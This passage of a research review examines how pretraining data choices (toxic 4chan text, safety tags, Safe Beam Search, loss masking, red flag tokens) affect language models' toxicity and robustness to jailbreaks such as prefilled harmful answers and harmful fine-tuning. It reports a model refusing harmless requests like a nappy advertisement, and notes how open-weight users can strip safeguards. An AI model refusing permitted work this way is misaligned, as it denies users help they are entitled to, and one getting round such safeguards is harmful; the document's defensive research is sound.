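Perhaps a model learns something from endorsement that it doesn't learn from depiction, such as how people sound when they mean what they say. Or perhaps the quantity mattered, since the 10% mixture added about two billion tokens of 4chan. Researchers could test this by replacing the 4chan posts with the same amount of court records, news reports and testimony about hatred, and then steering the model in the same way.

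Another difficulty is that Perspective scores a continuation's wording, so a steered model can improve its score by writing about a minority group without insulting it, by changing the subject, or by writing something bland and incoherent. If a steered model completed a story about Councillor Hale's rally without mentioning what Hale said, that would count as a success. The researchers tested recognition only in unsteered models, so it's unknown whether the steered models could still discuss hatred accurately.

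Releasing such a model openly also carries a risk, because users can leave out the steering, just as they can leave out an output filter. Without steering, the mixed model was about 48% more toxic than the clean one on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO changes the model itself, so it is harder to leave out, but further training can weaken it.

### Later evidence

The closest study to a replication is by Sam and colleagues, who trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models received only safe text throughout. Others also received altered versions of harmful text, starting at the beginning of pretraining or 20% or 60% of the way through. The alterations included rewriting the text to explain the danger, turning it into requests with refusals, and, for some models, tagging it.

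Before post-training, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. Linear probes separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly when the altered text came earlier in training, though the effect was slight without tags. Both findings fit the idea that a model benefits from some exposure to harmful subjects.

However, these models saw the harmful text only in altered form and learned refusals from it, which could have made them safer regardless of how well they understood harm. The probes' labels came from Maini and colleagues' rubric, which mostly scores text by its subject, so a probe could do well on them without detecting stance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also presents its results after post-training as consistent with this line of research, but it concerns text about how AI systems behave.

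A larger model may not need the extra toxic text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its pretraining. They prompted each version to continue stories about a malicious character and a harmless one, and took the difference between the average activations for the two as a direction for "evil". A usable direction existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early versions could still steer the finished model. They suggest that the direction forms early because evil is simple and common online.

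This doesn't refute the 4chan result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mainly tested whether they could make a model more evil, which may be easier than making it less toxic without side effects. They also didn't compare corpora with different amounts of harmful text. The clean Olmo-1B model also had a usable direction, since it responded to strong steering, but the 4chan text improved the trade-off between toxicity and damage to the model. In OLMo-3, preference training suppressed the evil trait and supervised fine-tuning did not, which matches the finding that DPO had the larger effect in Olmo-1B.

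*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* poses a more direct challenge, because its models became easier to control after text on a subject was removed from their training data. The researchers filtered out medical tokens, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The filtered model correctly refused about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

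The researchers argue that this is compatible with the findings on toxicity. A model trained without medical vocabulary can refuse whenever the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly consists of familiar words, so a model can't recognise it by unfamiliar vocabulary. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities.

Probes on the filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Telling depiction from endorsement is a similarly fine distinction, since both texts are about the same wrong. A model that has seen little text about hatred might learn to refuse the whole subject, but it would probably struggle to refuse to help with the post about immigrants while still helping with the testimony.

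Even if toxic text makes activations easier to steer, there may be better ways to control a model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite AxBench, a benchmark on which shifting activations did poorly compared with simple prompting and fine-tuning. They built the controls into pretraining instead. For each stretch of text, a separate part of their network receives a list of features that the upcoming words have or lack, and the model learns to rely on that list when predicting them. A user can later steer the model by changing the list.

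Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on educational web pages, with no added toxic corpus. It responded more strongly to this kind of steering than comparable open models did to prompts or activation shifts, and it kept responding when an adversary tried to counteract the steering through the text. They didn't test how the amount of harmful text affects control, but their results suggest that giving a model information about what a text contains during pretraining can make it easier to steer without training it on more abuse.

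## What does a model learn from tags on harmful text?

Li and colleagues mixed 4chan posts into C4 without labeling them, so the models had to learn what distinguished those posts using only the text. Other researchers keep harmful text in the corpus but add tags to it. The model learns which kinds of text go with which tag, and a developer can then use the tags to steer the model.

Small models trained with tags on harmful text write much less toxic text and resist some attacks better, with little loss of general ability. But most of the benefit seems to come from using the tag while the model writes, which steers it away from whatever the classifier flagged. No published experiment seems to have used a tag that separates depiction from endorsement.

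### Conditional training

An ordinary language model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*. In conditional training, developers attach a tag *c* to each text, and the model learns *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of the text given its tag. Because the tag is also text, the model still predicts one token at a time.

A user can put the good tag in front of a prompt so that the model continues it the way text with that tag usually continues. Or, as the model generates text, a program can check how likely the bad tag is to come next and drop the continuations where it is likely.

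By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text under the good tag is

*p*(*x* | good) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(good | *x*) / *p*(good)

Here *p*(good | *x*) is the chance that the classifier marks the text *x* as good. Given the good tag, a model that learned this perfectly would write as if it had trained only on text the classifier passed. The advantage over filtering is that the model also learns vocabulary and facts from the rest of the corpus.

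An early large example is *CTRL* (2019), by Keskar, McCann and colleagues. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) describes it as a 1.6-billion-parameter model with around 50 control codes. Many of the codes recorded only where a text came from. *BOLD* (2021) traces one to English Wikipedia and another, "Opinion", to a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds.

A tag that identifies a text's source doesn't require a toxicity classifier, so a news report can't get the wrong tag because of its vocabulary. But the source is only a rough guide to stance, since a forum for changing people's minds contains both objectionable opinions and the replies to them.

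### Good and bad sentences

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used tags that record a judgement. They split 1.95 million documents from the Pile into sentences, scored each sentence for toxicity, and put a good or bad tag in front of it. They then trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, a tiny scale by current standards.

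When the models wrote freely, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training with the good tag. Of the five methods Korbak and colleagues compared, including filtering, conditional training gave the best combination of low toxicity and general ability.

They also tried adding the tags late, after half or nine-tenths of the training data. Both resulting models produced more harmful text than one that had seen tags throughout. An automated adversary that searched for prompts that elicit harmful text had much less success against the conditionally trained model, but its success was still growing after ten rounds.

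The scores came from Detoxify, which ignores tone and intent, according to its documentation. Detoxify also assigned the tags, so the experiment measures how well a model can learn to avoid text that Detoxify flags. If Detoxify flagged quotations by mistake, a model that had stopped quoting people would get a better score.

Tagging by sentence limits the damage from such mistakes. In the article about Councillor Hale's trial, the quoted insult might get a bad tag, but the judge's condemnation two paragraphs later could still get a good one. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

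Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that the model got good results on toxicity with tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

### Scores and instructions

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues wrote their labels in ordinary words. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. One method, MEDA, adds a line such as "toxicity: 0.1" at the start of a sample. The other, INST, adds an instruction or description, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

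They classed samples scoring 0.5 or more as toxic, which made up 4.14% of the corpus, and tagged nine in ten of them. Samples scoring below 0.1 could get a non-toxic label, and those in between got no label. With INST, about 65% of the samples had no tag, so the models also learned to handle untagged text.

For comparison, the researchers trained models on a corpus in which they had replaced the toxic samples with non-toxic ones. The table shows how much each method reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic, averaged over four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters:

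| Method | With the non-toxic label in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic samples replaced | Not applicable | 17% |
| MEDA | 54% | About 11% |
| INST | 61% | About 7% |

When the prompt didn't include the tag, tagging reduced toxicity less than replacing the toxic text did. Adding the non-toxic instruction to the prompt made INST, the tagging method, far more effective, and toxicity fell by almost 70% in a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

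Tagging barely changed how well the models detected bias. Average scores on four tests rose by 1.4% with MEDA and 1.3% with INST, but by 2.5% when the researchers replaced the toxic samples. In the largest model, INST had a small lead, gaining 12.7% against 11.5%. This is weak support for the idea that a model needs labelled toxic text to recognise toxicity.

Finer labels were less useful. When MEDA gave a small model the exact score to two decimal places, toxic continuations fell by 7%, compared with 36% for the two fixed values. A small model may not get enough examples of each score to learn what it means.

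Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's errors carry over into the tags, and that anyone can prompt the model with the toxic label instead of the non-toxic one.

The classifier's errors matter most for text that depicts harm without endorsing it. BookCorpus2, a collection of books by unpublished authors, had the highest share of samples labeled toxic, at 18%, more than four times the share in the corpus as a whole. A set of web stories came next at 11%, while Wikipedia was below 1%. The labels may also describe only the opening of each sample, if Perspective already had the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues reported.

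The example that introduces the paper's methods illustrates the risk. The prompt describes a woman's "quest for 'facts'", with sceptical quotation marks, and begins to report what she asserts about all African-Americans. The ordinary model continues that they "are lazy and that they should all live in public housing". The INST model, with its non-toxic instruction, has her assert that Black people in Philadelphia have had equal treatment in voting.

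Prabhumoye and colleagues present the second continuation as the better one, and it is more pleasant. But the prompt sets up a critical report of somebody's prejudice, and such a report might well contain the first continuation. The instruction removed the prejudice from what the woman says and left a sentence that no longer makes much sense.

### Rewriting, refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues combined tags with several ways of changing harmful text. They used 1.7-billion-parameter models and the 0-to-5 safety scores, which mostly reflect a page's subject.

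Llama 3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as podcast scripts, textbook chapters, talks, or conversations between a parent and child, producing over 100 billion tokens. The prompts required it to keep the main ideas, explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. An early prompt produced summaries that skipped critical details. A later one included the statement that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

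That principle is sensible, but rewriting also changes the text's stance. The testimony of the child on the bus is damning for the man without a word of disapproval, and a rewrite would have to add some. It would also remove the novelist's silence about Hale. A model trained mainly on such rewrites would see plenty of wrongdoing, but nearly always with an explanation attached, so it would get little practice at inferring an author's attitude.

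Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became refusal dialogues. One speaker asks for something harmful based on the page, and the other politely refuses, explains why, and may suggest an alternative. Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education. If the original page was a detailed history of a bank fraud, the dialogue might teach the model to refuse to help with fraud, but it would leave out most of the history.

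Finally, they scattered the warning tag through unsafe text only. Tagging 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than tagging 3% or 10%.

To test the models, they first gave them ordinary post-training with some safety examples, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. Then they trained the models further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Harmless training like this often weakens refusals. These were the attack success rates afterwards:

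| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and Safe Beam Search | About 8% |

The models without tags averaged between 42.7% and 43.5% on nine general tests, so the changes to the data had almost no effect on these scores.

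Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained on only the safest pages did worst because it had never seen unsafe patterns and hadn't learned how to respond to them. That's plausible, though a difference of five points could have other causes. The fall after adding refusal dialogues is easier to explain, since the dialogues closely resemble the test. Maini and colleagues also write that with moral education the model begins to "internalize principles". The test can't distinguish this from more practice at refusing, because the moral lessons came from the same dialogues.

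### Safe Beam Search

The tag affects the output through a method called Safe Beam Search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, called beams, and extends the most probable ones. The safe version works as follows:

1. Extend each beam with several likely next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
2. For each candidate, calculate the probability that the warning tag would come next.
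3. Discard the half of the candidates for which that probability is highest.
4. From the rest, keep the most probable texts as the new beams, and repeat.

Suppose a model is writing a news report and has reached "Hale told the rally that immigrants are". With invented numbers and room for two beams, the next step might look like this:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows | Result |
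|---|---|---|---|
| vermin | 40% | 3% | Discarded |
| criminals | 20% | 2% | Discarded |
| welcome | 5% | 0.5% | Kept |
| workers | 3% | 0.4% | Kept |

The report now falsely states that Hale welcomed immigrants. A real search has more beams, so it might find a vaguer but accurate sentence, such as "Hale insulted immigrants." It would still tend to avoid the quotation.

At every step, the method discards the half of the candidates that most resembles flagged text, however safe or unsafe the candidates are. This hardly matters in a recipe, but an article about a hate crime loses half its candidates even if all of them are legitimate reporting.

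Tags appear at random in about one of every 20 positions in a flagged text and nowhere else, so the probability that a tag comes next should be about 5% times the probability that the text is flagged. The tags therefore mostly train the model to predict the classifier's verdict on the whole text, and give it little information about which sentence caused that verdict.

The first tag also shows that the text is flagged, so the model can then predict more tags without using the content. A long stretch without tags is strong evidence that a text is safe. If the content alone made a flag 50% likely, 100 tokens without a tag would reduce that to about 0.6%. Safe Beam Search can still work in principle, because it only compares candidates with each other, but it may have to rely on differences between very small probabilities.

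### How much the tag contributes

In the results of Maini and colleagues, the last drop, from 20.0% to about 8%, comes from adding the tag and Safe Beam Search together, so it doesn't isolate the tag's effect under ordinary decoding. Safe Beam Search can't be tested without the tag either, since a model that has never seen the tag has no useful probability for it.

The paper compares tagging in pretraining, where the attack success rate was about 8%, with tagging only in fine-tuning, where it was about 30%, and concludes that tags have to be there from the start. The 22-point gap probably overstates the advantage of tagging in pretraining, because the fine-tuned model seems to have had standard pretraining, without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. A fairer comparison is between each model's rate with and without tags. Tagging in fine-tuning reduced the rate from 38.8% to about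 30%, and tagging in pretraining reduced it from 20.0% to about 8%. Tagging in pretraining still reduced the rate more, but by a smaller margin.

Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, found that the best time to introduce tags and altered text depends on the decoding method. With Safe Beam Search, models were generally safest when both were present from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining was often better. They suggest that an early start gives the model more training in linking the tag to unsafe text, and that only Safe Beam Search uses this link directly. The exception was automatically optimised attacks, which Safe Beam Search resisted better after a delayed start.

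I think the cleanest evidence on the tag itself comes from a different design. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, split text into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. (This is a different team from the one that studied 4chan.) They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with verdicts in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither. Then they attacked each model by writing the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for it:

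| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining did not reduce this attack's success rate unless post-training also taught the model to use them. When it did, the verdicts cut the success rate by more than half. INST showed a similar pattern, where the label had little effect until someone put it in the prompt.

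A model may also learn a tagged text's claims as true despite the tag. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that fine-tuned models on invented documents with a disclaimer at the top saying they were false. The disclaimers reduced the models' belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. If the same happens in pretraining, a hateful pamphlet with a warning tag could still teach a model the pamphlet's false crime statistics.

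### When the tag covers reporting and fiction

A model learns what a tag means from the text the classifier flagged. If the classifier flagged only endorsements of hatred, steering the model away from the tag would steer it away from endorsing hatred. If it also flagged reports, histories and novels that depict hatred, the model's easiest way to avoid the tag would be to avoid the subject.

Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 3.5% of FineWeb's pages discuss hate or violence and another 0.3% promote it. If a developer tags only the pages that promote it as bad, a perfectly trained model given the good tag would write about hate or violence in about 3.5% of its texts (3.5 out of the remaining 99.7), all of them depictions. If the developer also tags the pages that discuss it as bad, that share falls to zero.

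Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, and they are most likely to mistakenly tag reports that quote the hate at length. A steered model would therefore probably still discuss hatred, but in general terms and without repeating what anyone said.

The model may still have learned the difference between depiction and endorsement. A tagged model was trained on the flagged reports and can draw on them when it isn't steered. This is an advantage over filtering, which removes the reports from the training data. But a developer who always applies the steering loses much of that advantage on the subjects where it matters.

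### What the over-refusal tests measure

To check whether their models had become too cautious, Maini and colleagues gave them 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that seem harmful or controversial. They had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refusing and fully refusing. The safety-pretrained models were at least as helpful as the ordinary one. Maini and colleagues nevertheless mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction.

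This test is useful for detecting outright refusal, and a model that had learned to avoid every sensitive subject should do badly on it. But it can miss subtler avoidance, because an answer counts as helpful if it attempts the task and is mostly relevant. A summary of Hale's trial that left out what Hale said could pass. The judge was checking for refusals and had no source text to check quotations against. With 300 requests, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

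Later tests are less favourable, although they use everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, mostly unrelated to harm. Sam and colleagues found that introducing tags earlier slightly raised refusals under Safe Beam Search, but the remaining answers were more often helpful.

Li, Tang and colleagues tested SafeLM, the model released by Maini's team, and judged 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. SafeLM refused to write an itinerary in Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan, on the grounds that the style was not "culturally appropriate". It also refused to write an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

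These refusals are silly, but they can't be traced to one part of the training, because SafeLM was trained on refusal dialogues as well as tags, and its post-training data differed from the ordinary model's. On another measure, a judge preferred SafeLM's answers to a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary model's.

None of these tests required a steered model to report a hateful speech accurately, continue a crime novel or translate a victim's statement. A tag that does not distinguish depiction from endorsement would do the most damage on these tasks.

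### Verdicts that follow the text

Each verdict in *Beyond Safe Data* judges the segment just before it, which avoids a weakness of random tags, that they can appear before the passage they label. Li, Tang and colleagues found that frequent verdicts worked better. In smaller models, the attack described above succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% with one every 1,000. Their main model was also slightly more helpful than the ordinary one on the Alpaca requests, at 96.0%, so regular verdicts needn't cause over-refusal.

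They also built a world of invented drugs in which they could define harm exactly. A statement that a drug causes heart failure was harmless, because a patient might need to know it. The same fact was harmful when stated in the other direction, naming the drug in answer to how one could cause heart failure.

Removing only the harmful statements still let attackers get harmful answers 31% of the time, apparently because the model had inferred the reverse of what it read. Removing every mention of a bad outcome meant attacks almost never succeeded, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of those questions were about side effects, which the model had no chance to learn. Keeping the side effects and adding verdicts gave an accuracy of 75.0% and an attack success rate of 7.6%.

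This is the closest thing to a test of a tag that is not applied to depictions, and the result is encouraging. But the invented world is much simpler than real text, because every statement has a known category and nobody quotes anybody.

Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, gave the verdicts on real web text. It wrongly flagged under 4% of harmless answers across the researchers' tests, but about 24% of those in XSTest, which collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Nobody seems to have measured how it treats news reports or fiction in the pretraining data.

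Li, Tang and colleagues put an end-of-text marker after each unsafe verdict to teach the model to stop writing. Stopping is right when the model is halfway through instructions for breaking into a car. But if the classifier wrongly flags the paragraph that quotes Councillor Hale, the model would learn to quote the insult and stop before reaching the judge's condemnation.

The protection also depends on the company that runs the model. To keep the verdicts working after customers had fine-tuned the model, the researchers mixed in a few of their own training examples and prompted it to begin each answer with a verdict. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out these measures. Without them, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 21% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and from 7% to 80% after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

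## Can a model learn to recognise harmful text without learning to write it?

To some extent it can, at least in a model with a billion parameters. Conditional training keeps harmful text in the corpus and tags it as bad, but the model still learns to write it, and anyone who has the model can prompt it with the bad tag. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to let models learn from harmful text without training them to write it. Their models became better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, and they wrote less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way. The tests do not show whether such a model can still quote an insult accurately when a task requires it.

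### Two roles for every word

A language model uses each token of its training text twice, first as a target to predict from the tokens before it and then as context for predicting the tokens after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the token's target role and context role. SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a method from Wang and colleagues, removes or reverses the target role of harmful tokens and keeps their context role.

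A classifier first gives each token a label *l*, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises this loss, summed over all the tokens *x*ᵢ in a document:

*L* = −Σ [ *l*ᵢ · *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *l*ᵢ) · log *p*(*x*ᵢ) ]

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives the token after processing everything before it. For harmless tokens, this is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting them. For high-risk tokens, a developer can choose any *f* that doesn't reward prediction. Wang and colleagues tested two:

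- Masked loss sets *f* to 0, so the model gets no reward or penalty for predicting the token.
- Unlikelihood loss sets *f* to log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)), which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability.

Suppose a rebuttal reads "They called my grandparents vermin. That was a cruel lie", and the classifier marks only "vermin" as high-risk. With invented probabilities, four of the words would contribute these losses:

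| Word | Probability from the model | Ordinary training | Masked loss | Unlikelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandparents | 5% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| vermin | 20% | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| cruel | 4% | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| lie | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to predict "vermin" after "They called my grandparents". Masked loss leaves that word out of the training objective, and unlikelihood loss trains the model to make it less likely. All three methods train the model to predict "cruel" and "lie".

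Suppose a training text reads "They called my grandparents vermin. That was a cruel lie", and the loss is masked on "vermin". The second sentence would be odd if the first had said "heroes", so to predict it well, the model has to register that "vermin" is an insult and that the writer rejects it. The masked word affects training only through later predictions like these, so the model learns whatever about "vermin" helps to predict the rest of the text.

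The text around a masked insult may condemn it, approve of it or do neither. If a supporter quotes Councillor Hale's insult and adds "About time", the model trains on the approval, which could help it learn that the same insult appears in texts with opposite stances. A post in which every token is high-risk contributes nothing under masked loss.

Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, tested the mechanism on a small scale with GPT-2. They put a made-up signature into 100 company emails and trained one copy of the model normally and another with the loss masked on the signature. When they prompted each copy with the start of the signature, the normal copy completed it in all 100 samples and the masked copy in none.

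In a second experiment, they masked an odd three-word phrase in emails that always ended with a particular notice when the phrase appeared. When prompted with the phrase, the masked model produced the notice 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the normal model. The masked model could use the phrase as context without having learned to write it.

### The test on Reddit text

Wang and colleagues began with OLMo 1B, whose developers had strictly filtered its training corpus for toxicity. They took a copy from near the end of pretraining and trained it on the last four billion tokens, after replacing about 212 million of them (5%) with text from Reddit documents that the toxicity filter had removed.

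They then scored each Reddit sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1. Only 34 million tokens were in sentences that scored above 0.99, while 97 million were in sentences that scored below 0.0001. By these scores, nearly half of the text that the document filter would have discarded was clean. The five models differed in how they treated the three groups of sentences:

| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
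|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Trained normally | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Trained normally | Trained normally | Trained normally |
| Masked SLUNG | Trained normally | Masked | Masked |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Trained normally | Trained normally | Penalised |

To measure toxic writing, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe on each model's last layer with 8,000 labelled online comments and tested it on 2,000 others. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

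Both SLUNG models recognised toxic text better than the toxic baseline, which wrote significantly more toxic text than any other model. The control model wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising it. Training on the clean Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so familiarity with Reddit's style can't explain the gains. Wang and colleagues show these scores in a chart, averaged over three training runs per method.

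After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, every model recognised harmful text better than before, and the SLUNG models still had the best trade-offs.

In shorter runs, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens out of a billion. Adding more toxic text improved recognition both in ordinary training and with masked loss. It also made the models write more toxic text, but the increase was much smaller with masked loss. Unlikelihood loss did well with small amounts of toxic text and benefited less from large amounts. Each run used only one training seed, so small differences could be due to chance.

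The two versions also had different effects on ordinary text. Perplexity, the measure of prediction error, was about 10.8 on unseen text from OLMo's usual corpus for all the models that trained on Reddit. On harmless Reddit text, it differed:

| Model | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Masked SLUNG | 17.14 |
| Low-risk baseline | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | 17.41 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 17.91 |
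| Control | 18.78 |

Unlikelihood loss left perplexity about 4.5% higher than masked loss did. Wang and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model away from Reddit's writing style as well as from abuse. The model still predicted Reddit text better than the control, which was trained without the added Reddit text, so the penalty cancelled only part of the benefit of training on that text.

All of these models had already done nearly all of their pretraining in the ordinary way, so the experiment shows only that late training on toxic text can improve a model's recognition of it while adding little to how much the model writes. A model trained this way from the start might still be able to write abuse. Wang and colleagues propose training such a model as future work, and testing whether it would resist attempts to get around its safety training.

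### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information about toxicity from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled examples, so part of the judgement comes from that training rather than from the model. A model could have a high probe score and still answer badly when asked whether Hale's remark was hateful, and why.

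The comments' toxicity labels also don't necessarily reflect whether a comment endorses harmful text or only quotes it. A better test would give the probe the same insult made in a post, quoted in a news report and quoted in a rebuttal, and check whether its scores differ. That still wouldn't test whether the model can discuss the text accurately, because testing that requires having the model write something.

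*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises another possibility, since its filtered models may have recognised medical text only as text they hadn't trained on. Masked loss similarly divides text into sentences the model practises predicting and sentences it doesn't. If the activations reflect that division, a probe could detect it even if the model has no better concept of toxicity. This might partly explain why masked SLUNG beat the toxic baseline, although OLMo had practised predicting most of the same words earlier in pretraining.

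The medical experiments also show that probes can predict behaviour poorly. Probes did almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, but refusal of medical questions depended on how the data was filtered. The filtered model that learned to refuse them so well was trained with a placeholder in place of each medical token. A model that received those tokens as input but had their loss masked refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

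### The cost to quotation

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their models could quote abuse or write a convincing villain, but another of their experiments suggests a problem. They trained OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as high-risk. Then they asked questions that contained those names:

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
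| None on these facts | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The SLUNG models had learned facts about people they rarely named. When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the masked model answered that "she is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit". This is better evidence of understanding than a probe score, because the model answered a question using what it had learned. But the SLUNG models gave fewer correct answers than the ordinarily trained model. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grading against their own on 15 responses.

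The names are more relevant to quotation than the facts. Each name was in the question, so the model only had to copy it, and the original OLMo often did. Masked loss nearly eliminated this copying, even though it did not penalise it. If a model learned to treat insults the same way, it might report that Hale had said something offensive about immigrants but leave out what Hale said. It might also soften the man's words when translating the testimony of the child on the bus.

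The effect would probably be weaker in the Reddit experiment, where the masked sentences made up only about 3% of the training text. In the experiment on names, the researchers trained for three passes on a small dataset full of names. Still, a model would score better on the RealToxicityPrompts test if it softened a quotation.

### Marking the right words

SLUNG depends on its classifier, and many classifiers mistake a quoted insult for an endorsed one. If the classifier wrongly flags a sentence, the masked-loss version doesn't train the model to write it but keeps it as context, while the unlikelihood version trains the model not to write it. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem, so they didn't penalise the possibly toxic sentences. If the classifier misses an abusive sentence, both versions train the model to write it.

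The size of the marked passage matters too. The classifier marked one word in the worked example but whole sentences in the Reddit experiment. In the earlier rebuttal, "'Immigrants are vermin' is what they said about my grandparents, who built half this street," the quotation and the answer to it share a sentence. If the classifier flags that sentence, masked loss removes the training signal from the answer as well, and unlikelihood loss penalises the model for defending the grandparents. The method works as intended only when the condemnation is in a separate sentence that the classifier doesn't flag.

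Masking also doesn't stop the model from learning from harmful text as context. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with wrong but plausible ones and recorded their positions. Masking the loss on the wrong words repaired none of the damage to the model. Giving each wrong word a marker that the model could use when predicting later words repaired about 40%. The result suggests that a developer might do better to combine masking with a visible tag, although wrong words aren't the same as hateful ones.

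### Red flag tokens

A different approach leaves the model able to write harmful text and trains it to announce when it is doing so. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, fine-tuned three open chat models of this kind, built on Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5. The training loss had three parts:

- The first rewarded the model for producing a special token, the red flag, during a harmful answer.
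- The second kept the rest of that answer as it would have been without the flag.
- The third kept the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The company running the model can monitor the probability of the red flag and block an answer when that probability passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.1% or 1% depending on the model. They counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. The models stopped nearly all attacks in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the answer or asked repeatedly to get the model to comply, and their scores on general tests barely fell. Attacks that altered the models' internal activations still succeeded against Mistral and Phi-3.5.

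The flag is more useful than a probe score as evidence of recognition, because the model produces it and a program can act on it. It also needn't interfere with quotation, since a company could block flagged text in a homework helper and allow it in a tool for novelists. But Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that the flag's meaning depends on the training data, which consisted of answers to plainly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones. Only 40 of their harmless test prompts were worded like harmful requests, and they report no separate test on journalism or fiction, so the model might flag a fictional villain's threat as readily as a real one.

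Red flags also give no protection once users have the model's weights, since users can then ignore the flag. SLUNG doesn't rely on the person running the model to act on a flag, though further training could teach the model to write what it had only learned to recognise. In the medical experiments, restoring the missing ability took less than a quarter as much text after masking as after replacing the tokens with a placeholder.

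### Other selective methods

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, and uses these estimates to choose about 2% of the tokens, which the model is then penalised for predicting. In a one-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 59.1% to 6.5%, compared with 35.7% after filtering out toxic documents. But perplexity rose by 19%, from 18.74 to 22.22.

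The form of the penalty may be partly responsible. Reducing a token's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the *IF-GUIDE* loss by 2.3 but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.009. The *IF-GUIDE* loss therefore still strongly favours reducing the probability of tokens that the model already almost never writes.

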